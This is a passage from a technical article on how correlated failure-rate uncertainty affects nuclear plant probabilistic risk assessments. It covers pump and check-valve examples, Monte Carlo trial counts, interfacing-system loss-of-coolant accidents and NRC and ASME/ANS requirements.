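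The formulas for identical components give a closer screen. For truncation only, the analyst could give each event in a group the square root of E(X²) instead of its mean, so that the product of two events is exactly E(X²), the correct mean for the pair. With an error factor of 10, the screening value for each pump is 2.7 times its mean, and the cut set in the example gets its correct value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. If three members of a group can appear together, the cube root of E(X³) gives the correct mean for triples and does not underestimate pairs.

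Analysts already use raised screening values for earthquakes. A component's failure probability depends on how hard the ground shakes, so Smith and colleagues advise generating cut sets with the strongest shaking the later analysis might consider. Otherwise the program could discard cut sets that matter only in severe earthquakes.

### Pumps, diesels and common cause

Deng calculated the effect of the correlation using industry-average failure rates for US plants and a 24-hour mission. Motor-driven pumps have a mean rate of 5.8 failures per million hours, so each pump has a 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ probability of failing during the mission. Emergency diesel generators have a mean rate of 800 failures per million hours, so each generator's probability is about 1.9 × 10⁻².

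For a single component, the mean differs from the point estimate because the formula 1 − e^(−λt) is slightly curved, but the difference is negligible at these failure rates. The table gives the means for components that fail together.

| Components that all fail | Separate rates | One shared rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1.94 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.81 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 |
| Three pumps | 2.70 × 10⁻¹² | 4.05 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15 |
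| Two diesels | 3.62 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 |

Deng used gamma distributions, with a shape parameter α of 0.5 for the pumps and 2 for the diesels. One failure multiplies the expected rate by 1 + 1/α, which is about 3 for the pumps and 1.5 for the diesels. After two pump failures, the expected rate is 5 times its original value, and multiplying 3 by 5 gives the ratio of 15 for three pumps.

The ratio is larger for the pumps, but the absolute error is larger for the diesels, so ranking the pairs by ratio alone would wrongly put the pumps first. Sampling separate rates underestimates the failure probability of the diesel pair by 1.7 in 10,000 and that of the pump pair by about 4 in 100 million.

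Deng also calculated the probability that two pumps fail from a common cause, which is 9.28 × 10⁻⁶. This is 160 times the correlated mean for two independent failures. The total probability of losing both pumps is 9.30 × 10⁻⁶ without the correction and 9.34 × 10⁻⁶ with it, a difference of 0.4%.

Deng's common cause figure for three pumps, 1.65 × 10⁻⁵, is higher than the figure for two pumps, although losing all three should be less likely. It is higher because the formula counts common causes that disable any two of the three pumps as well as those that disable all three. If one pump is enough to cool the reactor, the figure overstates the probability that common causes alone make the system fail.

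The correlation also matters when a common cause disables two of three pumps, because the system then fails only if the third pump fails independently. In Deng's model the common cause probability is a fraction of the pump's own failure probability, so the mean for this cut set depends on E(X²) and is again three times the point estimate if the fraction is known. To include this effect, a program must calculate the common cause probability from the pump's sampled value in each trial. Built-in common cause models are therefore useful if they take their uncertainty from the individual pumps, as one model in SAPHIRE does, according to Smith and colleagues.

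### How many trials are enough

Even with the right groups, too few trials can give a poor estimate. Deng derived the number required from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent trials approximately follows a bell curve. For a 90% confidence interval whose full width is a fraction q of the mean, the number of trials is

n = 4 × 1.645² × (σ/μ)² / q²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the quantity that the analyst wants to estimate.

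Deng found that one lognormal quantity with an error factor of 10 needs about 170,000 trials for a q of 2%. Since q is the full width of the interval, the estimate is within about 1% of the true mean. An analyst who accepts an error of 2% on either side needs a quarter as many trials. EPRI's recommended 25,000 trials give a full width of about 5%.

With an error factor of 3, the required number of trials falls to 16,500. This number is the same whether the mean is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, because the formula depends on the relative spread, not the size of the mean. Estimating the 95th percentile to the same precision takes more trials, 236,900 with an error factor of 10 and 54,232 with an error factor of 3.

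A shared rate makes the result for a pair more spread out, so it takes more trials. For two pumps, sharing increases the number of trials by a third, to about 290,000 for a q of 2%. Deng reports a factor of 2.67 because of an arithmetic error in the variance with separate rates, which the paper gives as 1.50 × 10⁻¹⁵ although its own formula gives 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. For three pumps with a shared rate, the formula for the number of trials gives about 1.2 million.

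Lognormal distributions with long tails need many more trials. For a pair of components that share one lognormal rate, Deng's formula gives about 130,000 trials for an error factor of 3, 1.2 million for 5 and 69 million for 10. With 25,000 trials and an error factor of 10, the 90% interval would extend roughly 50% either side of the mean. A typical run would also underestimate the mean, because much of it comes from rare high rates that a small sample may miss. An analyst could therefore underestimate the correction even after defining every group correctly.

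Estimating the total for a plant usually takes fewer trials than estimating the cut set with the largest relative spread. Deng shows that when cut sets vary independently, their high and low values partly cancel, and that the largest cut sets determine the number of trials. Cut sets that share a rate rise and fall together, so they cancel less, but the total still never takes more trials than the cut set with the largest relative spread. A precise total does not guarantee precise values for the individual cut sets, which matters if the analyst wants to rank them.

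Latin hypercube sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. In an example from Smith and colleagues, 50 Latin hypercube trials were about as accurate as 200 ordinary ones. The example was easy because the system failed if either of two components failed, and none of the distributions had long tails. But the method should also help with a long-tailed shared rate, because it always draws the right proportion of values from the tail. For a single pair, the analyst can calculate E(X²) directly instead of sampling.

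### Simulating failure times from SAPHIRE cut sets

A newer method, SURE (Simulated Uncertainty and Reliability Estimation), takes cut sets from SAPHIRE and simulates when components fail. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed it for long space missions without maintenance, where failures are too common for the usual rare-event approximations. *Advancing Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Critical Systems Using Python and Time Simulations* (Paulos, Tirone and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

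SURE imports the minimal cut sets and the uncertainty data for each basic event. In each trial, it draws a failure time for every basic event. If a valve can fail either open or closed, the earlier failure rules out the other. A cut set occurs when the last of its events occurs. The system fails when its earliest cut set occurs, if that time falls within the mission.

Paulos and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft thruster with four valves, using 100,000 trials. For a three-year mission with the lowest of their three failure rates, SURE gave a failure probability of about 0.01%, while SAPHIRE gave 28%. They attribute the difference mainly to SURE requiring several things to go wrong before the system fails and using gamma distributions instead of exponential ones.

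Most of the gap comes from how SURE models failure times. Its published results can be reproduced by drawing a failure rate for each event and setting the failure time to exactly one divided by that rate. A valve with a known rate of 1 failure in 100,000 hours would then always last exactly 100,000 hours. Under the constant-rate model that SAPHIRE uses, the same valve has a 23% chance of failing within three years. SURE's much lower figure is therefore evidence that SAPHIRE overstates the risk only if real valves fail at such predictable times.

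The published algorithm also does not group events that share a rate. All the valves in the test have the same gamma distribution, but the algorithm makes a separate draw for each basic event. If the distribution describes one unknown rate for the valve type, this is the mistake described in the pump example. With separate draws at the lowest failure rate, a given pair of valves has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of both failing in the same way within three years. With one shared draw for that failure mode, both valves would fail at the same moment, and the chance would be about 4 in 1,000.

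## Valves in series between high-pressure and low-pressure piping

In a pressurized water reactor, the coolant around the core is at about 15.5 megapascals (2,250 pounds per square inch). The emergency cooling systems connect to the same pipes, but parts of these systems can withstand only much lower pressures. *Interfacing systems loss-of-coolant accident in Oconee-1 pressurized water reactor* describes how some of this weaker piping runs outside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Two or more closed valves in a row keep the high-pressure coolant out of the weaker piping. If all the valves fail, the coolant can burst this piping, causing what engineers call an interfacing-system loss-of-coolant accident.

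These valves have to stay shut, so even though they are in series, the failure logic is AND, and high pressure reaches the low-pressure piping only if they all fail. EPRI identifies simultaneous valve ruptures in this accident as a case where state-of-knowledge correlation can be significant, even though the correlation usually has little effect on a plant's total risk.

The accident attracted attention because the coolant escapes outside the containment, where pumps cannot collect it and return it to the core as they can after a leak inside. Radioactive material can also follow the coolant into the environment. *Probabilistic Analysis of the Interfacing System Loss-of-Coolant Accident* (Leverenz, Garcia and Kelly, 1978) calls the identification of this accident one of the important findings of the Reactor Safety Study.

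*Interfacing Systems LOCA at PWRs* (Bozoki and Kohut, 1987), a draft report by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the NRC, assumes that a leak outside the containment always damages the core unless operators stop the leak. For a small unstopped leak inside the containment at Indian Point 3, in New York, it gives a 0.57% probability of core damage.

### Why the failure rate is so uncertain

Most of the valves in the Brookhaven study are check valves, which let water flow towards the reactor and close when pressure pushes the other way. Indian Point 3 had four low-pressure injection lines, each with two check valves holding back the coolant. The valves in a line do the same job, and analysts have no separate failure history for each.

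Bozoki and Kohut judged the available failure rates unsuitable because they mixed check valves of different types and sizes from many reactor systems. They searched instead for leaks from 1972 to 1985 at the boundary between the reactor and its emergency cooling systems. They based their leak rates on 28 cases in which coolant leaked past two valves into an accumulator (a pressurized tank of emergency water) and on two leaking valves in low-pressure injection lines. The two groups of valves had accumulated about 2,700 and 2,600 valve-years of service.

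By the end of 1985, the industry had not reported a ruptured check valve disc, the most serious failure, and the largest leak on record was about 200 gallons a minute. At Indian Point 3, the relief valves on the low-pressure piping could handle 740 gallons a minute. To estimate the frequency of larger leaks, Bozoki and Kohut plotted leak frequency against leak size, fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales and extended it beyond the data.

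They also widened the uncertainty distribution by judgment, raising the error factor from 4 to 10, to cover doubts about the sizes of the recorded leaks, the total valve-years and how they had interpreted the events. An error in any of these would make the estimated rate wrong for both valves in a line, so it makes sense to treat the rate as shared.

Valves at one plant may also leak more often than average. Millstone 2, in Connecticut, reported five leaks into an accumulator in 1977 alone.

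### The formula for two valves

Bozoki and Kohut's model has three inputs:

- L is the rate at which a valve fails at random, per year.
- D is the probability that a valve fails when it suddenly has to hold back the pressure.
- T is the period over which a failure can remain undetected, in years, which is usually the time between tests.

Suppose the valve nearer the reactor fails first. The other valve may then fail at random later in the period, or it may fail at once when the pressure reaches it. The probability that both have failed by time *t*, in that order, is approximately

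L²t²/2 + LDt.

The corresponding failure rate at time *t* is L²t + LD, which averages L²T/2 + LD over the period. Bozoki and Kohut double this to allow for either valve failing first, so the average frequency with which both fail is at most

L²T + 2LD.

The first term contains the square of one uncertain rate, L, so its mean is E(L²)T. Using [E(L)]²T instead leaves out the variance of L. The second term contains the product of two different parameters, L and D, so its mean is 2E(L)E(D) unless their estimates are correlated because they share data or judgments.

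For leaks above 100 gallons a minute, Bozoki and Kohut give L a median of 1.58 × 10⁻³ per year and an error factor of 10, so its mean is 4.20 × 10⁻³ and its mean square is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. Squaring the mean gives 1.76 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low by a factor of 7.1, as it is for any pair with this error factor. D has a mean of 2.81 × 10⁻⁴. Indian Point 3 tested the valves in its low-pressure injection lines about every four months, so T is one-third of a year.

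| Frequency per line, per year | One shared rate | Separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| L²T | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2LD | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is 5.3 times as high with a shared rate. The ratio is less than 7.1 because the second term does not change.

The estimates of L and D are not completely independent. L is estimated from leaks and D from nine valves that failed to close again, but both calculations use the number of valve-years in low-pressure injection lines. If that number is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. This matters little here, because even perfect correlation between L and D would raise the total by only 16%, although it would make the second term 3.9 times as large.

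### What the Brookhaven draft did

Bozoki and Kohut took the shared rate into account. They calculated the mean square of L directly from its lognormal distribution and used it in the formula, so they did not need to sample. Their published frequencies for Indian Point 3 can be reproduced from their inputs, and replacing the mean squares and cubes with powers of the means gives the frequencies for separate rates.

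| Lines at Indian Point 3 | Valves in series | Shared rates, as published | Separate rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure injection | 2 check valves | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 |
| High-pressure injection, group B | 2 check valves | 5.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 |
| High-pressure injection, group A | 3 check valves | 2.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 |
| Residual heat removal suction | 2 motor-operated valves | 1.80 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 |

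The frequencies are per year and account for the reactor being at power 72% of the time. The first three rows each cover leaks through four lines at more than 98 gallons a minute, the most the plant's normal supply could replace. The last row covers leaks through a single line that cools the reactor after shutdown. Its ratio is lower partly because the leak rate for motor-operated valves has an error factor of 5.

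The two rows for pairs of check valves differ because the plant tested the group B valves only at refuelling, about every 18 months. A longer T makes the L² term a larger share of the total, so the ratio moves closer to 7.1.

For leaks large enough to threaten the low-pressure piping, the correction is somewhat smaller. Bozoki and Kohut let the error factor rise to about 14 at 2,000 gallons a minute, but L is much lower at that leak rate, so the 2LD term matters more. Their published frequency for leaks above 2,100 gallons a minute implies a ratio of roughly 4.

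The draft also applied the correlation to different types of valve. Bozoki and Kohut found no reports of motor-operated valves failing on demand in the way they needed to model, so they used the check valve figure for D as an upper bound. At Oconee 3, in South Carolina, two check valves and a motor-operated valve protect each low-pressure injection line. All three valves therefore have the same estimate of D, and the calculation for Oconee uses the means of D² and D³ where those powers appear.

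Later results do not show whether analysts continued to do this. The Brookhaven team's summary papers report accident frequencies without the valve calculation behind them. A later NRC study of a plant designed by Babcock & Wilcox put the probability of a severe accident of this kind at about 2.2 in a million per reactor-year, but readers cannot tell from that total how the analysts averaged the valve rates. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* (Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) includes an expert elicitation for the accident, but valves can share a rate whether it comes from experts or from records.

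### Adding a third valve

For three identical valves in series, the same reasoning gives an average frequency of at most

L³T² + 6L²DT + 6LD².

For three valves, the first term contains the cube of L. With an error factor of 10, the mean of L³ is about 360 times the cube of the mean of L. The inputs used for two valves give a total for one line of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year with shared rates and 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ per year with separate rates. For the group A lines in the table, Bozoki and Kohut multiplied the result by three because the plant leak-tested the second and third valves less often than the first.

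The difference could affect a decision about whether to install another valve. With separate rates, adding a third valve appears to make the accident about 400 times less frequent, whereas with shared rates it becomes about 15 times less frequent.

Half of the mean cube comes from values of L above 0.56 per year, in the far tail of the distribution. At that rate, each valve would develop a large leak about every two years, and the operators of a plant with a dozen such valves would surely notice several large leaks a year.

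Suppose operating experience rules out any rate above 0.1 per year. Cutting off the distribution at that rate reduces the multiplier for L³ from about 360 to 46. The multiplier for L² falls only from 7.1 to 4.5, so the correction for two valves is much less sensitive to the tail.

### Leak testing and other influences

Leak testing can change the estimate far more than the correlation does. Without testing, T in the formulas becomes very long, because a valve could stay failed for years before anyone noticed. One more failure would then let coolant into the low-pressure piping.

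Bozoki, Kohut and Fitzpatrick, in *PWR Interfacing System LOCAs*, calculated the effect for a generic plant:

| Leak testing | Core damage frequency from this type of accident, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.26 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every 18 months | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Every nine months | 8.42 × 10⁻⁷ |

Testing every 18 months reduces the frequency by a factor of about 100. Halving the interval reduces it by a further factor of about four, consistent with a term proportional to the square of the interval. If the plant tests every 18 months while reducing power, which is cheaper than delaying a restart, the frequency is 6.11 × 10⁻⁶. Bozoki and colleagues concluded that a minimum testing requirement would be the most cost-effective way to reduce the risk.

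Frequent testing also makes the correlation less important, because it shrinks the L²T term but not the 2LD term. If Indian Point 3 had tested the two valves in each low-pressure injection line every month, the ratio between the shared and separate calculations would have been 3.3 instead of 5.3.

Widening the distribution raised the estimated frequency for the low-pressure injection lines about ninefold, more than the correction for the shared rate did. With the original error factor of 4 and the same median, the frequency would have been about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year instead of 1.27 × 10⁻⁴.

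Where the leaking coolant goes also matters. At Indian Point 3, the low-pressure injection lines share an inlet with the accumulators. Boric acid in the accumulator water damages the accumulator's check valve, and Bozoki and Kohut estimated that this valve would fail to hold back a leak 93% of the time. Most leaks would then flow mainly into the accumulator, inside the containment. The accumulator would not divert the other 7% of the 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ leaks per year, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

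The treatment of common cause failure is more open to question. Bozoki and Kohut included no separate term for it, arguing that D already accounts for it. But their value for D is only about 3 in 10,000. If, for illustration, the second valve had a 1% chance of failing along with the first, replacing D with 1% would raise the second term to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ per line, twice the L²T term even after the correction for the shared rate.

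Later results from the same team show how much the whole estimate could change. In the 1987 draft, the frequency of core damage from accidents that bypassed the containment at Indian Point 3 was about 1 in a million per year. Bozoki, Kohut and Fitzpatrick, in *Interfacing System LOCAs at PWRs*, give results for three unnamed plants, ranging from about 3 in a billion to 3 in a million per year, and say that the frequency of leak testing was the dominant factor. The plant with the lowest figure is evidently Indian Point 3, because its core damage frequency in the plant's own PRA is the same as Indian Point 3's. The new estimate is about 400 times lower than the draft's, and Bozoki and colleagues do not explain the change.

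## Whole-plant results: when the correction matters and what regulators require

A correction that multiplies the estimate for a pair of valves by five can barely change the total for a plant. EPRI reported in 2008 that the state-of-knowledge correlation generally raised core damage frequency by less than 10% in "several sample PRA models".

EPRI's finding concerns baseline models, which describe a plant as it is rather than a proposed change to it. EPRI wrote its guidance for accidents that start inside a plant while the reactor is at power. When it reported the finding, it did not give the number of models, name the plants or state how wide the failure-rate distributions were.

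EPRI also did not describe how anyone had checked that the models grouped the right components, and it acknowledged that some plant models were not set up to handle the correlation correctly. In a model with incomplete groups, the program would draw separate rates for identical pumps, and the measured rise would be small even if the true effect was large. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the effect on a plant's total is often small, but it does not set an upper limit on the effect at any one plant. EPRI's reasons for expecting a small effect are more useful, because an analyst can check them against a plant's own cut sets.

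### Why the total changes so little

The correlation raises the mean of a cut set only if the cut set contains at least two events from the same group. Many cut sets combine different kinds of failure, such as a loss of outside power, a diesel generator that fails to start and an operator's mistake. EPRI expects a small effect on the total when a plant has many cut sets and most of them, including the dominant ones, contain no correlated events. If correlated events appear in the dominant cut sets, the effect can be large.

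Common cause failure also reduces the correction's effect on the total. The two pumps in the first example each fail 3 times in 1,000 demands. If 5% of a pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the common cause term is 150 in a million. The probability that both pumps fail independently is about 9 in a million, and the correction for an error factor of 5 multiplies it by 2.6, to 23 in a million. The total for the pair rises by only 9%, from 159 to 173 in a million. The total for Deng's pumps, which had narrower uncertainty and a larger common cause term, rose by only 0.4%.

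Plant-specific data reduce the effect by letting analysts split large groups of components into smaller ones. An analyst might start with one generic failure rate for every motor-driven pump in a plant. Once the plant has enough records to estimate separate rates for its service water pumps and its emergency injection pumps, a cut set with one pump of each type no longer contains two events that share an estimate. The ASME/ANS standard, the main US standard for PRA, calls for plant-specific data on the equipment that matters most to safety, so EPRI expects the effect to shrink as data improve. But two redundant pumps in the same system usually stay in the same group, and they are the pair most likely to appear together in a cut set.

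These reasons apply less well to new reactors. Drouin and colleagues expect failure rates there to be more uncertain because some components have no operating history, so analysts must rely on generic data or expert judgment. This makes the distributions wider and leaves less plant-specific data for splitting the groups. EPRI's figure of less than 10% comes from work on the existing fleet and should not be applied to new designs.

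The valves between high-pressure and low-pressure piping are an exception even at existing plants, because an accident there depends on several similar valves failing together, and their failure rates are very uncertain.

### Keeping the change below 10%

As mentioned earlier, the correction raises the total by f × (M − 1), where f is the share of the point estimate that comes from cut sets with correlated events and M is their multiplier. This follows from the corrected total, which for a point estimate of P is

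P(1 − f) + PfM = P[1 + f(M − 1)].

The total therefore rises by less than 10% if

f × (M − 1) < 0.1.

The table compares the largest share that this formula allows for lognormal distributions with the limits that EPRI published.

| Correlated events | Error factor | EPRI's limit on f | Limit from the formula | Rise in the total at EPRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 18% | 17.8% | 10% |
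| Two | 5 | 8% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Two | 10 | 2% | 1.6% | 12% |
| Two | 30 | Much less than 1% | 0.14% | – |
| Three | 3 | 3% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Three | 5 | 1% | 0.6% | 17% |
| Three | 10 | Much less than 1% | 0.03% | – |

EPRI also used lognormal distributions, so the choice of distribution does not explain the differences. It described its limits as approximate and took them from empirical calculations in a 2004 technical report. Rounding probably accounts for some of the differences. If the calculations used sampling, too few trials could also have missed rare high failure rates and underestimated M, which would make the limits too lenient. That would fit the rows for an error factor of 5, but not the row for three events with an error factor of 3, where EPRI's limit is stricter than the formula's. The differences are too small to change EPRI's general point, but the formula is more accurate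 and just as easy to use.

An analyst should also add the effects of different groups before comparing the result with 10%. Suppose pairs with an error factor of 3 make up 10% of a plant's point estimate, pairs with an error factor of 5 make up 4%, and pairs with an error factor of 10 make up 1%. Each share is well below EPRI's limit for its error factor. The three groups raise the total by 5.6%, 6.4% and 6.1%, for a combined increase of 18%.

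To use either set of limits, the analyst must know which cut sets contain correlated events. EPRI conceded that this approach would be difficult on a large scale and gave simpler guidelines for everyday use.

### Why a change in risk is more sensitive

A 10% error in the total would rarely affect a decision. The NRC's main benchmark for core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year, and a 10% rise would push a plant over it only if the plant's point estimate was already above 0.91 in 10,000.

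But plant owners often use a PRA to estimate how much a proposed change would increase the risk, for example if they want to test some valves less often. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC sets out how it judges such increases:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | How the NRC treats the proposal |
|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
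| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| More than 10⁻⁵ | Would not normally consider it |

The owner also has to meet a second set of limits, each ten times lower, for large early release frequency. This is the estimated frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

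Suppose a plant has a point estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, of which 2 × 10⁻⁷ comes from cut sets in which two identical valves both fail. The owner proposes to double the time between tests. Each valve is then twice as likely to be in a failed state when the plant needs it, so the pair's contribution quadruples. The point estimate of the increase is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is in the lowest range.

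If the valves' failure rate has an error factor of 10, the correct mean for the pair is 7.1 times the point estimate. The correction raises the plant's original total by only 6%, because the valves contributed just 1% of it. But the proposal changes only the cut sets with both valves, so the correction multiplies the whole increase by 7.1, to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. That is in the middle range, so the owner now has to show that the plant's total is low enough. The increase would still be in the middle range with an error factor of 5, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, but just inside the lowest range with an error factor of 3, at 9.4 × 10⁻⁷.

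EPRI warned about this in general terms, noting that the effect on a change in risk depends on which cut sets contribute most to the result. The effect can also be negligible. Suppose a plant owner wants to keep running with one of a system's two pumps out for repair. The probability that the system fails rises from E(X²), when both pumps have to fail, to E(X), when only the remaining pump has to fail, so the increase is E(X) − E(X²). With a mean failure probability of 3 in 1,000 and an error factor of 5, ignoring the correlation makes this increase about 0.5% too high.

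If the system has three pumps instead, any one of which is enough, taking one out raises the failure probability from E(X³) to E(X²). The remaining two pumps still have to fail together, so the correct increase is about 2.6 times what separate rates would give. An analyst can therefore infer little from a small correction to the baseline total about the correction a particular proposal needs.

### Mean values in Regulatory Guide 1.174

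The NRC asks plant owners to compare propagated means with its limits. It calls formal propagation of the uncertainty the best way to account for the correlation, and cites the 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan.

Drouin and colleagues trace the choice of the mean to a 1997 NRC staff paper. The staff reasoned that the agency's safety goals were already meant to be compared with means, and that a mean reflects some of the uncertainty because it depends on the whole distribution. In typical PRAs, the mean fell between about the 70th and 80th percentiles. For a lognormal distribution, that means an error factor between about 6 and 16. If the NRC had asked for medians instead, the correlation would have mattered much less to its decisions, because it barely changes the median for a pair of identical components.

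As an exception, the guide allows an owner to use a mean calculated without the correlation after demonstrating that the correlation is unimportant. One way is to show that most of the contributing cut sets or accident sequences do not contain several events that rely on the same parameter.

The version of this exception that EPRI quoted in 2008 gave the same example of how to show that the correlation was "unimportant", but did not specify what it had to be unimportant to. The current version adds "to the regulatory decision under consideration". This is a better test, because a 5% correction could decide a case very close to the limit, while a 50% correction makes no difference to a proposal whose estimated increase is a hundredth of the limit.

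The NRC describes its numerical boundaries as approximate, so a small difference near one does not automatically decide the outcome. It reviews a proposal more closely as the result approaches a boundary. The NRC is stricter about programs in which owners approve changes themselves. In these programs, an owner whose result exceeds a limit cannot treat the limit as met, but may submit more information for the NRC to review. An uncorrected mean could do more harm in such a program because the proposal might never reach the NRC.

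Revision 3 of the guide, issued in January 2018, was still the latest version in February 2026, according to the NRC's list, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. Regulatory guides describe methods the NRC accepts. They are not regulations, and an owner may use another method if that method gives the NRC a sufficient basis for its decision.

### The ASME/ANS standard

The detailed requirements come from a standard published jointly by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). Two of them deal directly with the correlation, QU-A3 for the mean core damage frequency and QU-E3 for the uncertainty around it. Other provisions extend both to large early release frequency.

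The standard traditionally had three capability categories, each requiring more detail, realism and plant-specific information than the one before. The table uses the wording EPRI quoted for Categories II and III, and Drouin and colleagues' account of Category I.

| Category | Mean (QU-A3) | Uncertainty (QU-E3) |
|---|---|---|
| I | A point estimate is enough if the correlation is unimportant | An estimated range, with a basis for it |
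| II | Estimate the mean, accounting for the correlation "when significant" | Estimate the range, accounting for the correlation |
| III | Calculate the mean by propagating the distributions with the correlation | Propagate the distributions with the correlation, by Monte Carlo or a comparable method |

The NRC expects Category II to be good enough for most uses. If the correlation is important, Drouin and colleagues want even a Category I analysis to meet the Category II requirements, so an analyst cannot ignore it by choosing the lowest category.

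For Category II, the requirement for the mean includes the words "when significant", but the requirement for the uncertainty range does not. Drouin and colleagues nevertheless accept a range calculated without the correlation if the correlation is unimportant. This is risky if the analyst judges importance only by looking for correlated events in the same cut set, because that check can justify only an uncorrected mean. In the earlier example with 16 single-valve cut sets, the mean was right but the standard deviation was only a quarter of its correct value. In practice the damage is limited, because EPRI found that most uses of a PRA do not require the owner to give decision-makers a range.

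The current edition of the standard dates from March 2024. It made only minimal changes to the 2022 edition, which had removed Category III, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024). The 2022 edition also added an appendix defining the verbs used in the requirements. The definitions matter for QU-A3, where the two higher categories had differed largely in the verbs "estimate" and "calculate".

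Owners who follow the NRC-endorsed edition of the standard still use the three older categories in licensing. The NRC endorses the standard through its *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (2020), which was the latest revision on its *Power Reactors (Division 1)* list in August 2025. That revision kept the endorsement of the 2009 edition, apart from some definitions, according to the text reproduced in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022).

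The NRC has a separate trial guide for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*. It first issued the guide in March 2022 and reissued it in 2026 with minimal changes, according to a notice reposted by Daeryun Law (2026).

### The steps in NUREG-1855

Drouin and colleagues' report, which the NRC publishes as NUREG-1855, Revision 1, turns these requirements into three steps.

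In step D-1, the analyst describes the uncertainty in each input. Category I allows a simple range. Category II calls for a probability distribution for every significant basic event, and Category III for every basic event. For accidents that start inside the plant, a basic event is significant if the share of risk from cut sets containing it, called its Fussell-Vesely importance, is more than 0.5%, or if the risk would more than double if the event were certain to happen.

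Step D-2 is the calculation. When the correlation is important, the analyst solves the model for its cut sets, groups the basic events that share data, and samples each group as described earlier. The analyst runs enough trials for the mean to settle.

To judge whether the estimated mean has settled, the analyst calculates its standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of trials. If a plant's core damage frequency has a mean of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard deviation of 4 × 10⁻⁵, then 10,000 trials give a standard error of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 2% of the mean. Drouin and colleagues let the analyst stop when the standard error reaches a small preset value or when more trials no longer change it much. The preset value is the safer rule, because going from 10,000 trials to 11,000 reduces the standard error by only about 5%, however imprecise the mean still is.

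In step D-3, the analyst compares the mean with the NRC's limits and considers whether the remaining uncertainty could change the outcome.

Category II has a weak point in step D-2, where the analyst needs to propagate uncertainty only through the significant cut sets, those that together make up 95% of the risk or individually contribute more than 1%. If the analyst ranks the cut sets by their point estimates, those with correlated events will rank too low, and some may end up in the 5% left out. In the extreme case where that 5% consists entirely of pairs with an error factor of 10, the omitted correction would be about 30% of the plant's total. With an error factor of 5, it would be about 8%. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that the Category II mean is only an approximation, and they warn separately about cut sets lost to truncation. Category III avoids the ranking problem by requiring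 the analyst to propagate uncertainty through every cut set that survives truncation.

### Whether shortcuts save work

EPRI offered shortcuts because some existing models could not handle the correlation and Category II called for an estimate but gave no method for making one. For a baseline model, the analyst may use the percentage difference between the mean and the point estimate from a full calculation already done for a similar plant. For a particular decision, the analyst may use the point estimate directly if the cut sets that determine the result contain no correlated events.

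In both cases, EPRI preferred grouping the events properly and running the full calculation to using the shortcut. It called the comparison with another plant potentially subjective and complex. It also warned that checking the cut sets for a particular decision might be impractical, because someone would have to review them in detail.

Drouin and colleagues argue that proving the correlation unimportant can take at least as much work as including it, because the analyst has to find out which events share data either way. Entering the groups in the software is then a modest extra step. They accept that an owner may have good reason to leave the correlation out, for example if an existing PRA was completed without it.

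Their argument is strongest for a model that the owner will use repeatedly. The analyst can set up the groups once and reuse them for later decisions, updating them when the data change. An analyst who instead argues that the correlation is unimportant has to show this again for each new proposal, because each proposal affects different cut sets. In the two-valve example, a check based on the plant's total would have missed a sevenfold error in the increase.

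The argument is weaker when the result is far below the limit. Suppose the point estimate of an increase is 10⁻⁸ per year, no cut set contains more than one correlated pair, and no error factor exceeds 10. Even if every cut set needed the full correction, the increase would be only 7.1 × 10⁻⁸, well under 10⁻⁶. The shortcut saves work here because the analyst does not need to identify the correlated pairs. The NRC's guide allows this kind of simple bounding calculation when a result is very small compared with the limit. However, the bound depends on the assumption about pairs. If some cut sets could contain three correlated events, the multiplier would be 360 and the bound would rise to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high to show that the increase is below the limit.

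Apostolakis was willing to leave the correlation out when ranking components by importance, and EPRI made a similar exception for some ranking schemes, including the industry's method of sorting equipment by its importance to safety. One practical reason was that common PRA software calculated importance from point estimates.

The correlation can still change a component's ranking. Suppose a pump appears only in cut sets with an identical pump, and those cut sets make up 0.4% of a plant's point estimate. The pump falls below the standard's 0.5% cutoff for a significant basic event, but with an error factor of 5, its correct share is about 1.0%. The exception is therefore reasonable only if a pump just below the cutoff would still be unimportant after its share more than doubled.

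## Components that are similar but not identical

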